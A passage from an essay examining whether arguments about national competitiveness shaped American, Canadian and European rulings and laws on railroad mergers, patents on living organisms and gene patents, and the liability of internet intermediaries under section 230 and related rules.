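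The four dissenters did not rely on trade with Asia either. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the Sherman Act does not mention maintaining competition. He read "combination in restraint of trade" as an agreement to keep outsiders out of a business, which two merging railroads were not doing. He also thought judges should consider a statute's consequences, if at all, only where its words are doubtful. Justice Edward White argued that owning shares in a state-chartered company was not commerce, so Congress had no power over it. The foreign trade argument did not change the result or, so far as the opinions show, any justice's vote.

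### Why the two cases came out differently

The wording of the two laws explains most of the difference. A railroad broke the 1887 Act only if its preference was "undue" or if it charged different prices in "substantially similar" circumstances. Applying those words required asking why the prices differed, and on the San Francisco route the reason was competition from foreign ships. The Sherman Act prohibited "every" combination in restraint of trade. Since 1897 the Court had refused to consider whether a restraint was reasonable, so Hill's lawyers could not tie their evidence about the public good to any phrase in the statute. In 1911 the Court limited the Act to unreasonable restraints. But under the modern test, courts mainly consider whether a practice harms competition, so a defendant still has difficulty arguing that the nation needs the practice to beat foreign rivals, as the later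 litigation over mobile-phone chips shows.

The railroads also asked for different things. The Texas and Pacific wanted the ICC to consider undisputed facts about one route. The U.S. Supreme Court could grant that without making a forecast, and it left the judgment about particular rates to the ICC. Hill's lawyers wanted judges to accept a prediction about trade with Asia over many years and to set aside a statute's ordinary meaning on that basis.

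Justices Harlan and Brown sided against the railroads in both cases. In 1896 they dissented, arguing that the commission should not consider foreign shipping when it judged rates. In 1904 they were on the winning side and gave no weight to predictions of financial ruin.

### Hill's Pacific trade after 1904

There is little evidence that Hill's defeat in court damaged the trade with Asia. His two giant steamships, the *Minnesota* and the *Dakota*, began sailing there after the decision. American exports to Japan rose from under $8 million in 1896 to more than $50 million in 1905, the year after the ruling. The 1905 figure exaggerates the underlying growth, because Japan was at war with Russia and bought heavily that year, and exports fell afterwards. The *Dakota* was wrecked off Japan in 1907, and the *Minnesota* left the Pacific service during the First World War.

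Hill mainly blamed a different rule. The ICC had begun to require railroads to publish their share of the rate on exports and to give notice before changing it. He complained that this let foreign shipping companies see exactly what price they had to beat. The complaint is plausible, because the rule bound American railroads but not ships sailing through Suez. In the import-rate case of 1896, Shiras had suggested that the commission could make railroads publish their joint rates with ocean carriers. The statute that had let the Texas and Pacific match foreign prices in private therefore also allowed the rule that exposed Hill's prices to his rivals.

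The holding company's defeat had little practical effect. Northern Securities distributed its railroad shares to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings, which left Hill and his allies in charge of both railroads. The two railroads continued to own the Burlington together, and in 1970 all three merged into the Burlington Northern with the approval of the ICC and the Supreme Court. Since 1920, Congress had allowed the ICC to approve railroad mergers it found to be in the public interest, and ICC approval protected the companies from antitrust suits.

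### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

The Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the ICC in 1996, now applies that public-interest standard. In July 2025 the Union Pacific, whose backers had fought Hill in 1901, agreed to buy the Norfolk Southern for about $85 billion. The Union Pacific serves the western two-thirds of the country and the Norfolk Southern serves the East. Together they would form the first coast-to-coast American freight railroad under one owner, with more than 50,000 route miles in 43 states.

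The companies say that a single railroad would end the delays when trains pass from one company to another at places such as Chicago, and that it would take freight from trucks. They also argue that, by reaching both oceans, it could win back for American ports some of the Asian cargo that now enters through Canada, and help American manufacturers compete abroad. Canada's two large railways, Canadian National and CPKC, already reach both oceans and carry that cargo into the American Midwest.

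Opponents include rival railroads BNSF and CPKC, chemical manufacturers, and Teamsters-affiliated unions. They argue that the merged company would carry about two-fifths of American rail freight and that customers with no other railroad nearby would pay more. They point to the months of gridlock that followed Union Pacific's purchase of Southern Pacific in 1996. They also argue that railroads could provide the promised coast-to-coast service by agreement, without merging, as BNSF and the eastern railroad CSX did for some container traffic in 2025.

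The Canadian comparison is weaker than it first appears. Canada has two competing railways that reach both coasts, whereas this merger would give the United States only one, at least until the remaining American railroads merged in response. Importers also choose Canadian ports for reasons unrelated to who owns the track. Prince Rupert in British Columbia is closer to Asia than Los Angeles is, and cargo that lands there avoids the American harbour maintenance tax. The railroads have a better answer to Northern Securities, because Hill's two lines ran side by side, whereas these two mostly meet end to end, so the merger would remove fewer direct choices for shippers.

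Unlike the judges of 1903, the board can weigh such claims directly. The statute requires it to consider the adequacy of transport for the public, the interests of employees and the effect on competition among railroads. Under rules the board adopted in 2001, large railroads must also show that a merger would enhance competition, not merely preserve it. A benefit to the nation's trade can help the applicants under the public-interest standard but does not excuse them from that requirement.

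Politics may also affect the decision. President Trump dismissed Robert Primus, a Democratic member of the board, in August 2025 and spoke favourably of the merger a few weeks later. If the board approves the deal, this will make it harder to tell whether the competitiveness argument had any effect.

The companies applied in December 2025. On 16 January 2026 the board unanimously rejected the application as incomplete, without ruling on the merits. The application lacked, among other things, projections of the railroads' market shares after the merger, which the board needs to judge the effect on competition. The companies told the board that they would file again by 30 April 2026. The board has up to thirty days to accept an application, a year to gather evidence and ninety days to decide, so it would have until late August 2027 to rule on an application filed that day.

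## Patents on living organisms

The Texas and Pacific Railway could cite competition from foreign shipping in 1896 because the Interstate Commerce Act allowed for different "circumstances". Inventors can make competitiveness arguments more easily because patents exist to encourage invention, and almost any forecast about an industry has some connection with that purpose. From the 1970s, companies offered such forecasts when patent offices and courts were deciding whether anyone could patent a new bacterium, a mouse or a gene.

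### What a patent requires and where it applies

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, now usually twenty years from the application. In return, the inventor must publish instructions that other specialists could follow. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. It must also be the kind of thing the law covers, a requirement called patent eligibility, which has been the main issue in disputes over living things. Section 101 of the American statute covers any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". Courts exclude laws of nature, physical phenomena and abstract ideas, so nobody can patent gravity or a mineral found in the ground.

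An inventor can claim a process, which covers one way of making or using something, or a product, which covers the thing itself however anyone makes it. For a living organism, the product claim is worth far more than the process claim, because an organism such as a bacterium copies itself, and a rival who obtains one never has to repeat the process that created it.

Patents also apply only in the country that grants them. An American patent stops others, American or foreign, from selling copies in the United States, and a Japanese firm can obtain one on the same terms as an American firm. If the United States refuses to patent something, inventors of every nationality lose protection in the American market and keep whatever protection they have elsewhere. This weakens a competitiveness argument, which depends on foreign firms escaping the burden. An advocate can still argue that firms depend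 most on their home market, so weak American patents hurt American firms somewhat more than others.

### The oil-eating bacterium

In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium that could break down crude oil. Crews who treated spills with bacteria had to use a mixture of natural strains, each of which broke down one component of the oil, and only some of the strains survived. Chakrabarty had found that certain bacteria carry the genes for breaking down oil on plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome. He moved four plasmids into a single *Pseudomonas* bacterium that could not break down oil by itself.

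The patent examiner allowed Chakrabarty's claims to the method and to straw carrying the bacteria, but refused his claims to the bacteria themselves. The Patent Office's appeal board upheld the refusal, holding that the statute did not cover living things. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, a specialist federal court, twice ruled for Chakrabarty, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

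The government was already considering the effect on private investment when it appealed. In *Patenting Life*, a history of the subject, Kevles (2002) reports a Patent Office lawyer's recollection that the office wanted an early answer. It expected companies to invest heavily if they believed they could patent organisms, and thought a ruling against them years later would throw the industry into turmoil.

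The Court ruled 5–4 for Chakrabarty in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980). Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion relied mainly on the wording of section 101, which covers "any" manufacture or composition of matter. He also cited 1952 committee reports containing the phrase "anything under the sun that is made by man". Burger distinguished products of nature from human inventions, whether or not they were alive. In 1948 the Court had refused a patent on a mixture of natural bacteria because each species still behaved as it did in nature. Chakrabarty's bacterium was new and had abilities that no natural bacterium had.

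The government's best argument came from two later statutes. Congress had specially protected some plants in 1930 and others in 1970, which would have been unnecessary if section 101 already covered living things. Burger replied that in 1930 people had regarded even artificially bred plants as products of nature and had found them too hard to describe in writing. Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, answered that Congress had clearly thought it was creating something new, and that the 1970 Act expressly excluded bacteria. The case was close, but the dispute was over what Congress had meant, and foreign industry had no bearing on that question.

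### The industry's briefs

The Court had received ten amicus briefs by the end of January 1980, and Kevles counts only one that supported the government. Most of the industry's supporters made a growth argument, that patents would bring investment and new medicines. Four of the briefs also mentioned foreign rivals.

In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association (1980) made the clearest competitiveness argument. It told the Supreme Court that European governments were promoting genetic engineering, that some American investment and research was moving overseas, and that the United States could "lose its hold on this technology". Three biologists, Hood, Maniatis and Eisenberg (1980), filed with the California Institute of Technology and several academic associations. They warned of harm to American industry's "competitive stance" and cited a count in *Nature* of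 biotechnology patents since 1977, of which 124 originated in Japan and 39 in the United States. The New York Patent Law Association (1980) blamed a decline in American invention on weaker patent rights, and cited a speech by the chairman of DuPont that contrasted the United States with Britain, West Germany and Japan.

Genentech (1980), a four-year-old Californian company whose scientists had made bacteria produce human insulin, was less pessimistic. It mentioned the fear that America was losing its lead but said the situation was improving, quoting a magazine's judgment that American innovation in new industries was the envy of the world. It named genetic engineering as one of those industries.

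The manufacturers' evidence did not quite support their conclusion that research might leave the country if patents were refused. They cited a report that some companies would settle wherever the environment for research was most acceptable. This point concerned laboratory rules, which were a current issue in 1980 because the National Institutes of Health had issued safety guidelines for genetic experiments. Strict laboratory rules give foreign firms an advantage because those firms can work without them, but refusing patents would not, since a European company would have been equally unable to patent its bacterium in the United States. American companies could also apply for patents in Britain and West Germany, which, as the manufacturers noted in their brief, patented microorganisms.

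Genentech's stronger argument for product patents concerned copying. With only a process patent, a competitor could carry out the process once abroad, import the organism and let it multiply. It might also order the inventor's own organism from the public collection where inventors had to deposit samples. American competitors could copy in the same ways, so the argument did not depend on rivalry between nations. Genentech also suggested, as a fallback, that patents on plasmids, which are not alive, could satisfy the industry's needs. That concession makes it hard to believe that a defeat would have deprived the country of the technology.

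The Peoples Business Commission (1979), an activist group that Jeremy Rifkin helped to lead, filed the only brief opposing the patents. It agreed with the other briefs that patents would help the industry, but it argued that they should be refused because they would speed up genetic engineering. It feared that new microbes would escape, that companies would come to control living things, and that patents on higher animals would follow.

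### Whether the briefs mattered

Burger devoted most of his discussion of consequences to those fears about the dangers of genetic research. He wrote that the justices were "without competence to entertain these arguments", either to dismiss them or to act on them. Weighing them was "a matter of high policy" for Congress, which could hold hearings and make studies. He did not mention the industry's forecasts, but his reasoning applies to them too, because a court that cannot judge whether a microbe will cause an epidemic is no better able to judge whether an industry will move to Europe.

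Burger gave the growth argument limited weight. He wrote that the patent laws promote progress through incentives, and that a ruling might decide whether research would go faster or slower, "but that is all". He also observed that scientists had done a great deal of research without knowing whether they could patent the results. He used this point to answer Rifkin, but it also counts against the industry's claim that it needed the ruling.

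Genentech's brief warned the justices not to imitate King Canute by trying to command the tide of technology. Burger wrote that a ruling on patents would no more stop scientists than Canute could command the tides. The similarity suggests that somebody at the Court had read the brief closely, but the comparison is an old one and this may be a coincidence. If Burger did borrow it, he borrowed a point about the futility of stopping research, not one about foreign rivals.

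The lower court is a better comparison because it decided the same issue before and after the industry took part. It first ruled for Chakrabarty in early 1978. Genentech and the University of California filed their briefs that September, shortly after the news about insulin. In March 1979 the court ruled for Chakrabarty again, this time by four votes to one, and its opinion quoted from Genentech's account of its successes. The briefs may have made the judges more confident, but the judges had already reached the same result without them. General Electric's lawyer had played down the industrial stakes, arguing that his client had merely interbred bacteria, as farmers breed mules. The warning about Europe and Japan seems unlikely to have changed the outcome.

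Because Chakrabarty won, no one can say whether the warning was true. General Electric never sold the bacterium, but the Biotechnology Industry Organization's *BIO Celebrates 30th Anniversary of Diamond v. Chakrabarty Decision* credits the ruling with a large part in creating the biotechnology industry. Genentech sold shares to the public four months after the decision, and their price more than doubled on the first morning. However, investors had been financing such companies since 1976, and in December 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own patents on federally funded research.

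### The Harvard mouse

Harvard's cancer mouse has gone through more legal systems than most inventions. Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart injected a gene that promotes cancer into fertilised mouse eggs. The mice that carried it in all their cells developed tumours readily, which made them useful for testing suspected carcinogens and treatments. Harvard claimed both the method and any non-human mammal altered in this way.

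The United States granted the patent in April 1988 without a court case. The Patent Office had announced a year earlier that it would treat animals as patentable under *Chakrabarty*.

European examiners refused Harvard's application to patent mammals genetically engineered to be prone to cancer in 1989, because the European Patent Convention excludes "animal varieties". An appeal board sent the case back, saying that the exclusion did not cover animals in general and that the examiners should weigh the animals' suffering and the risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to mankind. The European Patent Office granted the patent in 1992. After opponents challenged it, the office narrowed the claims from mammals to rodents and, in 2004, to mice. The examiners counted the benefit to cancer patients, so Harvard did not have to show that European industry would gain.

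*Supreme Court of Canada finds higher life forms unpatentable*, a note by Harvard's law firm, Smart & Biggar, reports that Canada's Commissioner of Patents refused the claims to the animal in August 1995 and allowed the rest. Harvard lost in the trial court and won on appeal in 2000. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the refusal by five votes to four in *Harvard College v. Canada (Commissioner of Patents)* (2002). The Canadian statute used nearly the same words as the American one, including "manufacture" and "composition of matter".

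Justice Ian Binnie, dissenting, argued from foreign practice, which none of the American justices had done. He thought it desirable for countries with similar patent laws to reach similar results, because capital and technology can move. He listed the countries where the mouse had a patent, among them Japan and most of western Europe, and said that the Commissioner's approach sounded "a highly discordant note". He added that private investors were spending enormous sums on biotechnology and that the Patent Act existed to promote such research.

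Justice Michel Bastarache answered for the majority that the only question was what the words of the Act meant, not whether the judges thought the mouse should have a patent. Comparisons with other countries' patent systems were therefore "of limited value". In his view, the Act's purpose of encouraging ingenuity did not make every ingenious thing patentable. He read "composition of matter" as something a person mixes together from ingredients, which describes an injected egg but not a grown mouse. He did use foreign practice once, to support the distinction between higher and lower forms of life, because trade agreements let countries exclude plants and animals from patents.

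Binnie's concern about capital is only loosely connected to the case. The applicant was an American university and its licensee, DuPont, an American company. Refusing them a Canadian patent did not stop a Canadian inventor from patenting a mouse in the United States, a much larger market. The refusal might even have saved researchers in Canada money. Some countries have benefited from withholding patents. Switzerland had none on chemical processes until 1907, and by then its dye makers had built a large industry, partly by copying German products. Binnie's argument from the statutory text was stronger, since the majority accepted that the altered egg was an invention but had trouble explaining why the animal that grew from it was not.

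Both courts said that the legislature should settle the policy, but they disagreed about what should happen until it did. Burger allowed a patent because Congress had not excluded living things, while Bastarache refused one because Parliament had not clearly included them. These defaults decided the cases, and neither majority based its default on what foreign competitors would do.

### Schmeiser and the Canadian industry

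BIOTECanada, the industry's lobby, said that the ruling would remove the incentive to invest in the country, according to The Western Producer's *Life-form patents not allowed under existing law*. Because the decision went against the industry, this prediction can be checked, but a second ruling complicates the check by undoing much of the first one's effect.

Percy Schmeiser, a farmer in Saskatchewan, found in 1997 that some of the canola on his land survived Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. He had never bought the company's resistant seed. He saved seed from the surviving plants and sowed about a thousand acres with it the next year. Tests showed that at least 95 per cent of that crop was resistant. Monsanto had a Canadian patent on the resistance gene and on cells that contained it, but under the Harvard ruling it could not patent the plant itself.

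In *Monsanto v. Schmeiser* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada decided by five to four that a person who grows a plant uses the patented genes and cells inside it. The majority compared this to a builder who uses someone else's patented bricks in a wall. Schmeiser owed Monsanto nothing, because he had not sprayed the crop with Roundup and had earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola. The four dissenters thought the decision in effect gave Monsanto a patent on plants. In Canada, a patent on a modified gene and cell can therefore provide most of the control that a patent on the whole plant or animal would. Harvard obtained a Canadian patent in 2003 without the claims to the animal.

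The industry kept growing. Statistics Canada counted about 375 innovative biotechnology firms in 2001 and about 530 in 2005. Their revenue rose from roughly 3.6 billion to 4.2 billion Canadian dollars, as did their research spending. Farmers kept planting genetically modified canola until it made up most of the crop. These figures are enough to reject the strong version of the prediction, that investors would leave, but they do not rule out a smaller loss, since the industry might have grown faster under a different ruling. *Schmeiser* may also have reassured investors before they had time to leave, although this would explain only the years after May 2004. Most Canadian biotechnology firms made drugs and tests from proteins, genes and cells, which the 2002 ruling did not cover.

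### The European directive

European governments dealt with the subject through legislation, so lawmakers could consider economic forecasts without having to fit them into an old law. The European Commission proposed a directive on biotechnology patents in 1988, when officials worried about the American and Japanese lead. The European Parliament rejected it in March 1995, mainly over ethics, and passed a revised version in 1998.

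The preamble to the directive says that protecting biotechnological inventions will be of fundamental importance for the Community's industrial development. It says that genetic engineering needs large, high-risk investment, which only adequate legal protection can make profitable. To maintain and encourage that investment, it says, protection must be effective and the same in every member state, since differences between national laws would create barriers to trade. These reasons concern economic growth, and the preamble does not mention the United States or Japan, although the wish to catch up with them had helped to start the project.

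The directive required member states to let inventors patent a gene isolated from the human body, even one identical to the natural gene, if they disclosed an industrial use for it. Inventors could not patent the human body itself, or genetic changes that made animals suffer without substantial medical benefit. The Netherlands asked the European Court of Justice to annul the directive and lost in 2001.

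Legislators cited investment as their reason, so the growth argument had more effect here than in any of the court cases. It is less clear whether the argument was correct. European biotechnology grew, but for two decades after 1998 it remained well behind the American industry in venture capital and new companies. Both Europe and the United States granted gene patents for most of that time, so patents cannot explain the gap.

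### The Myriad case

Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, held patents on two human genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Certain mutations in these genes greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Some of the patent claims covered the DNA itself once it was isolated from the cell. Myriad charged more than $3,000 to test for the mutations and used its patents to stop other American laboratories from offering the test. In 2009 the Association for Molecular Pathology, along with researchers and patients, sued to have the claims struck down.

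The Biotechnology Industry Organization (2013) supported Myriad in the Supreme Court. So did the Intellectual Property Owners Association, which complained that "human gene patenting" misdescribed a claim to a specific isolated sequence, as JD Supra's *IPO Files Amicus Brief in Support of Respondents* reports. The industry mainly warned that companies had raised money by relying on gene patents, which the Patent Office had granted for around thirty years, and that investors would not pay for discoveries anyone could use. Several justices took up this concern, asking the challengers' lawyer why a company would spend heavily to find a gene it could not patent. Appeals to national interest came from both sides and were not limited to rivalry. Cancer Council Australia's brief for the challengers' side had a heading on health policy and national security.

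In October 2010, while the Myriad case was before the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting neither party. It argued that DNA cut out of the chromosome is an unpatentable product of nature, because the sequence is the same inside the body. It accepted patents on complementary DNA, or cDNA, which scientists make in the laboratory by copying a gene without the stretches that do not code for protein. The brief contradicted the Patent Office's practice of granting patents on isolated DNA, and the office's lawyers did not sign it. The Federal Circuit upheld Myriad's claims to isolated DNA anyway.

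The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2013 that isolated DNA was not eligible for a patent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that this was because Myriad had found an important gene but had not created anything. cDNA was eligible because a technician creates something new when making it. Thomas said concerns about the industry's reliance on old patents were better directed to Congress.

The Supreme Court's ruling in the Myriad case matched the government's brief almost exactly. That alone is weak evidence that the brief influenced the Court, since the government's side wins most Supreme Court cases. The opinion provides better evidence. Myriad had asked the justices to defer to the Patent Office's long practice, and Thomas replied that the government's own position weighed against deference. The brief thus removed one of Myriad's arguments. It probably did not change who won, because the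 justices were unanimous, but it may have helped settle where the Court drew the line between isolated DNA and cDNA.

Venture investment in American biotechnology rose from around $5 billion in 2013, the year of the ruling, to well over $20 billion in 2021. It rose even though European law still allowed patents on isolated natural DNA, which the ruling had barred. Low interest rates and the pandemic explain part of the rise. Companies could also still patent cDNA, altered proteins and drugs, where most of the money was.

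*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), which preceded *Myriad*, made it hard to patent a diagnostic test based on a natural relationship between a substance in the blood and a disease. In a 2022 law review article, A. Sasha Hoyt compared investment in diagnostics with investment in other industries and estimated that diagnostics investment was about $9.3 billion lower over the four years after *Mayo* than it would otherwise have been. The estimate depends on the comparison industries, and many other things affected them. Still, it is stronger support for the industry's warning, at least for diagnostics, than anything in the Canadian record.

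### Gene patents and later research

The challengers predicted that gene patents would hold back further research, and earlier studies seemed to support this. Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied Celera, which raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera kept nearly 1,700 genes under contractual restrictions for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. Those genes later had about 20 to 30 per cent less research and product development than genes that had always been public. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) notes that other work, based on citations, suggested that patents might reduce later innovation by 30 per cent or more.

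Comparing patented and unpatented genes would not show how patents affect later research, because companies choose which genes to patent. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that patented genes were already attracting more research before anyone patented them. The study therefore examined failed patent applications as well as successful ones. American law has required the publication of most applications filed since November 2000, whether or not they are granted. The study matched the exact DNA sequences in the claims to human genes, and then to later scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests.

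Sampat and Williams compared later research on genes in successful patent applications with later research on genes in unsuccessful ones that had looked equally promising beforehand. They also used the patent examiner as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes who gets a patent without otherwise affecting research, as Ouellette (2015) explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. Some examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants do not choose their examiner. If patents held research back, genes whose applications went to lenient examiners should have had less research later. In both comparisons, the average effect of a patent was close to zero.

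Celera's genes may have fared worse because the company sold access to its data under contract and kept the sequences out of the public databases, whereas a patent holder has to publish. Sampat and Williams also measured an average, which can hide the effect of an aggressive owner such as Myriad. DuPont, another aggressive owner, had demanded a share of products developed with the Harvard mouse. After the National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms for academics in 1999, research with such mice increased and took more new directions, Fiona Murray and her colleagues found.

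The 2019 study's result weakens the case against gene patents more than the industry's case for them. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams 2017) distinguishes the effect of existing patents on later work from the effect of stronger patents on the initial decision to invest. The warnings in *Chakrabarty* and *Myriad* were about the decision to invest. Testing them would require inventions that were alike except for the protection available, and the Harvard mouse is about the closest historical example. The 2019 study also does not test whether American firms gain on foreign ones.

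### The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act

The industry followed Thomas's advice and asked Congress to change the law. Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons introduced the current version of the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing that October. The bill would abolish the exceptions that judges have added to section 101 and replace them with a short statutory list. An inventor still could not patent a human gene as it exists in the body, but an isolated or purified gene would be eligible for a patent, which would reverse the main holding of *Myriad*. The bill has not become law.

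Tillis has defended the bill as necessary for the country's global competitiveness and national security. Supporters such as Andrei Iancu and David Kappos, both former directors of the Patent Office, also compare the United States with China, which grants patents on some diagnostic methods and software that American examiners refuse. They cite a 2017 article in which Kevin Madigan and Adam Mossoff identified almost 1,700 inventions that the American office had rejected as ineligible but that Europe, China or both had patented.

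The count of applications shows that the laws differ, but it shows less than it seems to about who gains. The inventors in the study held patents in China or Europe, so they could stop competitors there from copying their inventions. A Chinese company seeking a US patent on a new blood test faces the same refusal as an American one. Evidence that companies moved laboratories or trials abroad because of section 101 would strengthen the comparison, but the count does not provide it. The argument that uncertain eligibility discourages investment in diagnostics is better supported, and it does not depend on competition with China.

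Opponents include patient groups, makers of generic drugs, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case against Myriad. They expect higher prices and a return to single suppliers for genetic tests. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, the day Tillis, who did not run for re-election, leaves the Senate.

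## Liability of internet companies for their users' conduct

Internet companies in the 1990s wanted protection from lawsuits over what their users posted, whereas biotechnology companies had asked for a new legal right. Such internet companies are called intermediaries because they carry, host or link to material that others supply. Between 1996 and 2000, US and EU lawmakers limited the liability of intermediaries, and advocates have since credited the American rules with the country's lead in internet services.

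### The cost of answering for a million posts

Suppose a discussion site hosts a million posts and earns ten cents a year from each, or $100,000 in total. One post in a thousand is unlawful, usually because it defames someone, but the staff do not know which. If the law holds the site liable for every post, as it traditionally held publishers, the staff must read them all. At a minute a post and $60 an hour, that costs $1 million, ten times the site's annual revenue, so the site shuts down.

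Under notice-based liability, a site has to pay only if someone tells it about an unlawful post and it leaves the post up. Suppose a site receives complaints about 5,000 posts, 800 of which are unlawful. Investigating each complaint for half an hour costs $30, or $150,000 in total, which is more than the site earns. If the site ignores the complaints, and each unlawful post carries a 2 per cent chance of a $50,000 judgment, the expected cost is $1,000 per unlawful post, or $800,000 in total. Deleting all 5,000 posts costs about a dollar each, plus $500 in lost advertising, or about $5,500 in total. A sensible owner therefore deletes them all, including the 4,200 lawful ones.

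Full immunity removes the expense and the legal reason to delete posts. The 4,200 lawful posts stay up, and so do the 1,000 unlawful ones, unless the owner takes them down to please users or advertisers. People defamed by the posts can sue only the authors, who are often anonymous.

The owner's nationality makes little difference to these sums. A Swedish site with American readers can face the same suit in an American court, and an American site with Swedish readers must take Swedish law into account. As with patents, the law that applies depends on the market a company serves, so a generous rule helps domestic firms only because they usually find most of their early customers at home. American firms have one extra advantage in the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute that stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that American immunity would have barred. This protects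 companies that keep their assets in the United States.

### Section 230 and *Zeran*

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, was the publisher of an anonymous message accusing a brokerage of fraud. Because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive material, the court denied it the lighter liability that bookshops have. An earlier ruling had favoured CompuServe, a rival that did no screening, so companies had a reason not to moderate at all. Two congressmen, Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote an amendment to reverse the Prodigy decision. The amendment became section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996.

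The main clause of section 230 bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects companies that remove offensive material in good faith. Congress exempted federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so section 230 is no defence to a copyright claim.

Congress also wrote its reasons into the statute. It found that the internet offers a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse" and has flourished "to the benefit of all Americans". The first two policy aims are to promote the internet's continued development and to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market", where "competitive" refers to rivalry among sellers, as in antitrust law. The other aims concern parents' and users' control over what they receive, filtering software, and the prosecution of online obscenity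 and harassment. None of the findings or aims refers to foreign competitors.

The first appeals court to interpret the section read it very broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, an unknown person advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack on an America Online (AOL) message board and gave Kenneth Zeran's Seattle telephone number. By the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. He argued that Congress had protected intermediaries only as publishers, who are liable even if they don't know what they print. In his view AOL was still liable as a distributor, because distributors such as bookshops are liable once they know about the material, and AOL knew about the advertisements.

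In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997), chief judge of the federal appeals court in Virginia, rejected the argument that Section 230 protects internet companies only as publishers and leaves them liable as distributors for messages they keep up after a complaint. He held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that a company acts as a publisher when it decides whether to delete a message after a complaint. He also reasoned that companies could not carefully investigate every notice, given the volume of postings. Because they would be liable only for leaving messages up, they would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", and anyone who disliked a message could suppress it just by complaining.

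In Zeran v. America Online (1997), Judge Wilkinson came closest to discussing foreign affairs when he wrote that Congress was dealing with a problem "of national and international dimension". He was defending Congress's power to override state law. He justified immunity as a way to protect free speech and encourage companies to moderate, and neither reason depended on AOL having competitors.

Judges have since doubted whether Congress meant to protect a company that knows a post is defamatory and leaves it up. During oral argument in a later case, Justice Samuel Alito asked the government's lawyer, "You really think that Congress meant to go that far?" The lawyer said yes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*.

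### The copyright safe harbour and the European directive

Congress chose a notice-based rule for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which created "safe harbours" for companies that transmit, cache, host or link to material. A host is not liable for damages if it does not know of the infringement, earns no direct profit from infringement it can control, and removes material promptly after a proper notice. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The user who posted the material can object, and the host may restore it unless the copyright owner sues. The act does not require companies to search their own sites for infringing copies.

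The Senate committee that handled the bill presented the safe harbour as a growth measure, writing that without clear limits on liability, service providers might hesitate to invest in the internet's speed and capacity. The committee wrote more about foreign markets when it discussed the other half of the Act, which strengthened copyright protection for American films, music and software sold abroad. In 1998, then, the interests of American exporters counted in favour of copyright owners.

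The E-Commerce Directive, which European governments adopted in June 2000, applies the same rules to defamation, copyright and most other kinds of illegal content. A company that merely carries data is not responsible for what it transmits. A host is protected until it learns of illegal material, and must then act quickly. This gave European hosts less protection than section 230 in defamation cases, and roughly the same protection as American hosts in copyright cases. The directive bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. It has no detailed notice procedure like the one in American copyright law, and leaves such procedures to national law.

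The directive contains the plainest competitiveness argument of any law or ruling on intermediaries from this period. Its preamble states that electronic commerce can "enhance the competitiveness of European industry", and that the rules should be clear and consistent with international ones to avoid harming that competitiveness. It also cites jobs, growth, freedom of expression and trade between member states. The European industry nevertheless fell behind the American one, which had grown under a statute that mentions no foreign rivals. This does not prove the directive failed, since Europe might have done worse with stricter rules, but it shows that the presence of a competitiveness argument in a law reveals little about how the industry will later perform.

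### *Gonzalez v. Google*

In November 2015 gunmen from the Islamic State killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, at a restaurant in Paris. Her family sued Google under the Antiterrorism Act, arguing that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. A federal appeals court in California held that section 230 blocked most of the claims. The Supreme Court then agreed to interpret the section for the first time.

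NetChoice's *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) counts 47 briefs supporting Google. The summaries describe arguments about speech, start-ups, economic growth and the text of the statute, but none mentions a foreign company taking business from American ones. Summaries can omit minor points, but NetChoice, a trade association to which Google belongs, had every reason to present the industry's best arguments and is unlikely to have treated a warning that the country would lose the internet to China as minor.

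Briefs from Wikipedia's owner, the dating company Match Group and a group of economists discussed competition in the antitrust sense, arguing that lawsuits would hurt small sites more than large ones. The Progressive Policy Institute (2023), a centre-left think tank, made an economic growth argument, saying that the digital economy had kept creating jobs through the pandemic and needed stable law. A group of national security experts mentioned foreign adversaries, but as sources of propaganda that platforms might become more cautious about removing. Outside the court, Consumer Choice Center's *Biden Administration’s abandonment of Section 230 undermines tech innovation* predicted damage to "future American tech innovation". This argument was about the nation, but it also did not mention a rival country.

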